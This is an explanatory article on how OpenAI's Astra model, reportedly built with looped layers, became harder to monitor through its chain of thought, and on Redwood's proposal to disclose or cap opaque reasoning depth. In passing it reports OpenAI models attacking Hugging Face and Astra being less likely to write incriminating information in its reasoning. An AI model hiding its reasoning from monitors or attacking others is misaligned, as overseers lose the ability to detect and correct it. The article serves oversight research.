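These questions became urgent on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in its forthcoming Astra model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as writing that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

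Kahn reports several other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

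OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied the next day that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability". He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Other OpenAI researchers added that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. People on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing a design (TNW, 2026).

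If the reply is accurate, it rules out the worst fears, such as a model that reasons for 1,000 steps in vectors, which would be hundreds of times deeper than GPT-4. But OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4 or Astra, so nobody outside the company can check the claim or convert it into a number of steps. The reply also does not show how Astra compares with the models just before it. Redwood thinks those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

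The reply does not confirm looping either. Raschka thinks Astra is highly likely to use some form of it, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the same description.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

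### Greater ability or greater depth

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to more capable models and to how people use them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons, none of which involves looping. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Second, models have become better at controlling their own reasoning. Third, better training on ordinary text has made them much more capable when they write no reasoning.

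OpenAI also reports that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. This control increased during reinforcement learning, while the architecture stayed the same. That is fairly strong evidence, but it does not explain why Astra can do so much more without writing out its reasoning.

Raschka's simpler explanation for Astra's shorter reasoning is that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, needs about 80% more tokens than Sol to perform equally well, yet nobody seems especially worried that Sol is harder to interpret. But the comparison doesn't rule out depth as a cause, because larger models in a family usually have more layers, and OpenAI has not published how many Sol and Luna have.

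The horizon without written reasoning jumped in the first OpenAI model reported to use looping. The size and timing of that jump are the best evidence that architecture contributed to it. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause.

A rough calculation suggests that the reported depth could be enough to explain Astra's longer horizon. Among the open models tested for *Think Fast*, the horizon doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. On competition mathematics, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, or about 3.1 doublings. At that rate, the increase would take 2.3 times as many layers, which is within Redwood's range of two to three. But the researchers do not trust the exact rate, because deeper open models also tend to have more parameters and better training. Repeating layers may also help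 less than adding new ones.

OpenAI's November study of monitorability, which Pachocki co-wrote, gives some support to both explanations because it links better reasoning without a chain of thought to training as well as architecture. It does not show how much architecture contributed in Astra's case. OpenAI could find out by training two models that differ only in whether they have loops and comparing them at the same level of ability.

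If most of the change came from extra loops, a limit on depth would have prevented much of it. If it came mostly from better training, models will keep doing more in each pass even at the same depth.

### Disclosing or limiting hidden depth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, responded to Pachocki by asking for an industry-wide standard on monitorability with careful technical specifications. A week later, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could do:

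- **Report depth.** Companies would regularly publish the approximate range of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, and outside evaluators would verify it.
- **Share evidence.** About every six months, they would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own tests.
- **Publish a policy.** They would explain which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to use, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

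The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes that a company never releases, because an unsuitable design is easier to stop while it is still a prototype. Evaluators might not need to see the secret design, since they could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Redwood also suggests stating depth as a multiple of another model's depth, as Pachocki did with GPT-4, but using a model whose design anyone can inspect.

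Companies could report how well a model performs without written reasoning, either instead of its depth or alongside it. This is closer to what matters for safety, and it would capture improvements from better training that a measure of depth misses. But the result depends on how well testers get the model to use its abilities, and they can measure it only after training. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a test of this kind on Astra.

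In Astra's system card, OpenAI commits not to let monitorability decline further beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not given a figure for that limit. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Pachocki on the options, which include monitoring activations and getting models to write more of their reasoning. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture.

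A numerical limit on depth would restrict reasoning in vectors much more than looping. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model that reasons in text had a depth above 34,000, twice the highest figure for open ones. A limit at that level would probably allow every current model that reasons in text, but 1,000 vector steps in the 60-layer example would reach a depth about 150 times the limit. The same model could run all its layers six times and stay under the limit, with a depth of 30,960.

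The limit would also have to cover how companies run their models. A model like the one by Geiping and colleagues can repeat its layers 8 times in one setting and 64 times in another, with no change to its parameters. An inspector who checked only the design would not know which setting customers were using. A company could also train a shallow model on text from a much deeper one, which might pass on abilities that the shallow model would not develop by itself. Redwood therefore asks companies to disclose such training, even if the model they release is shallow.
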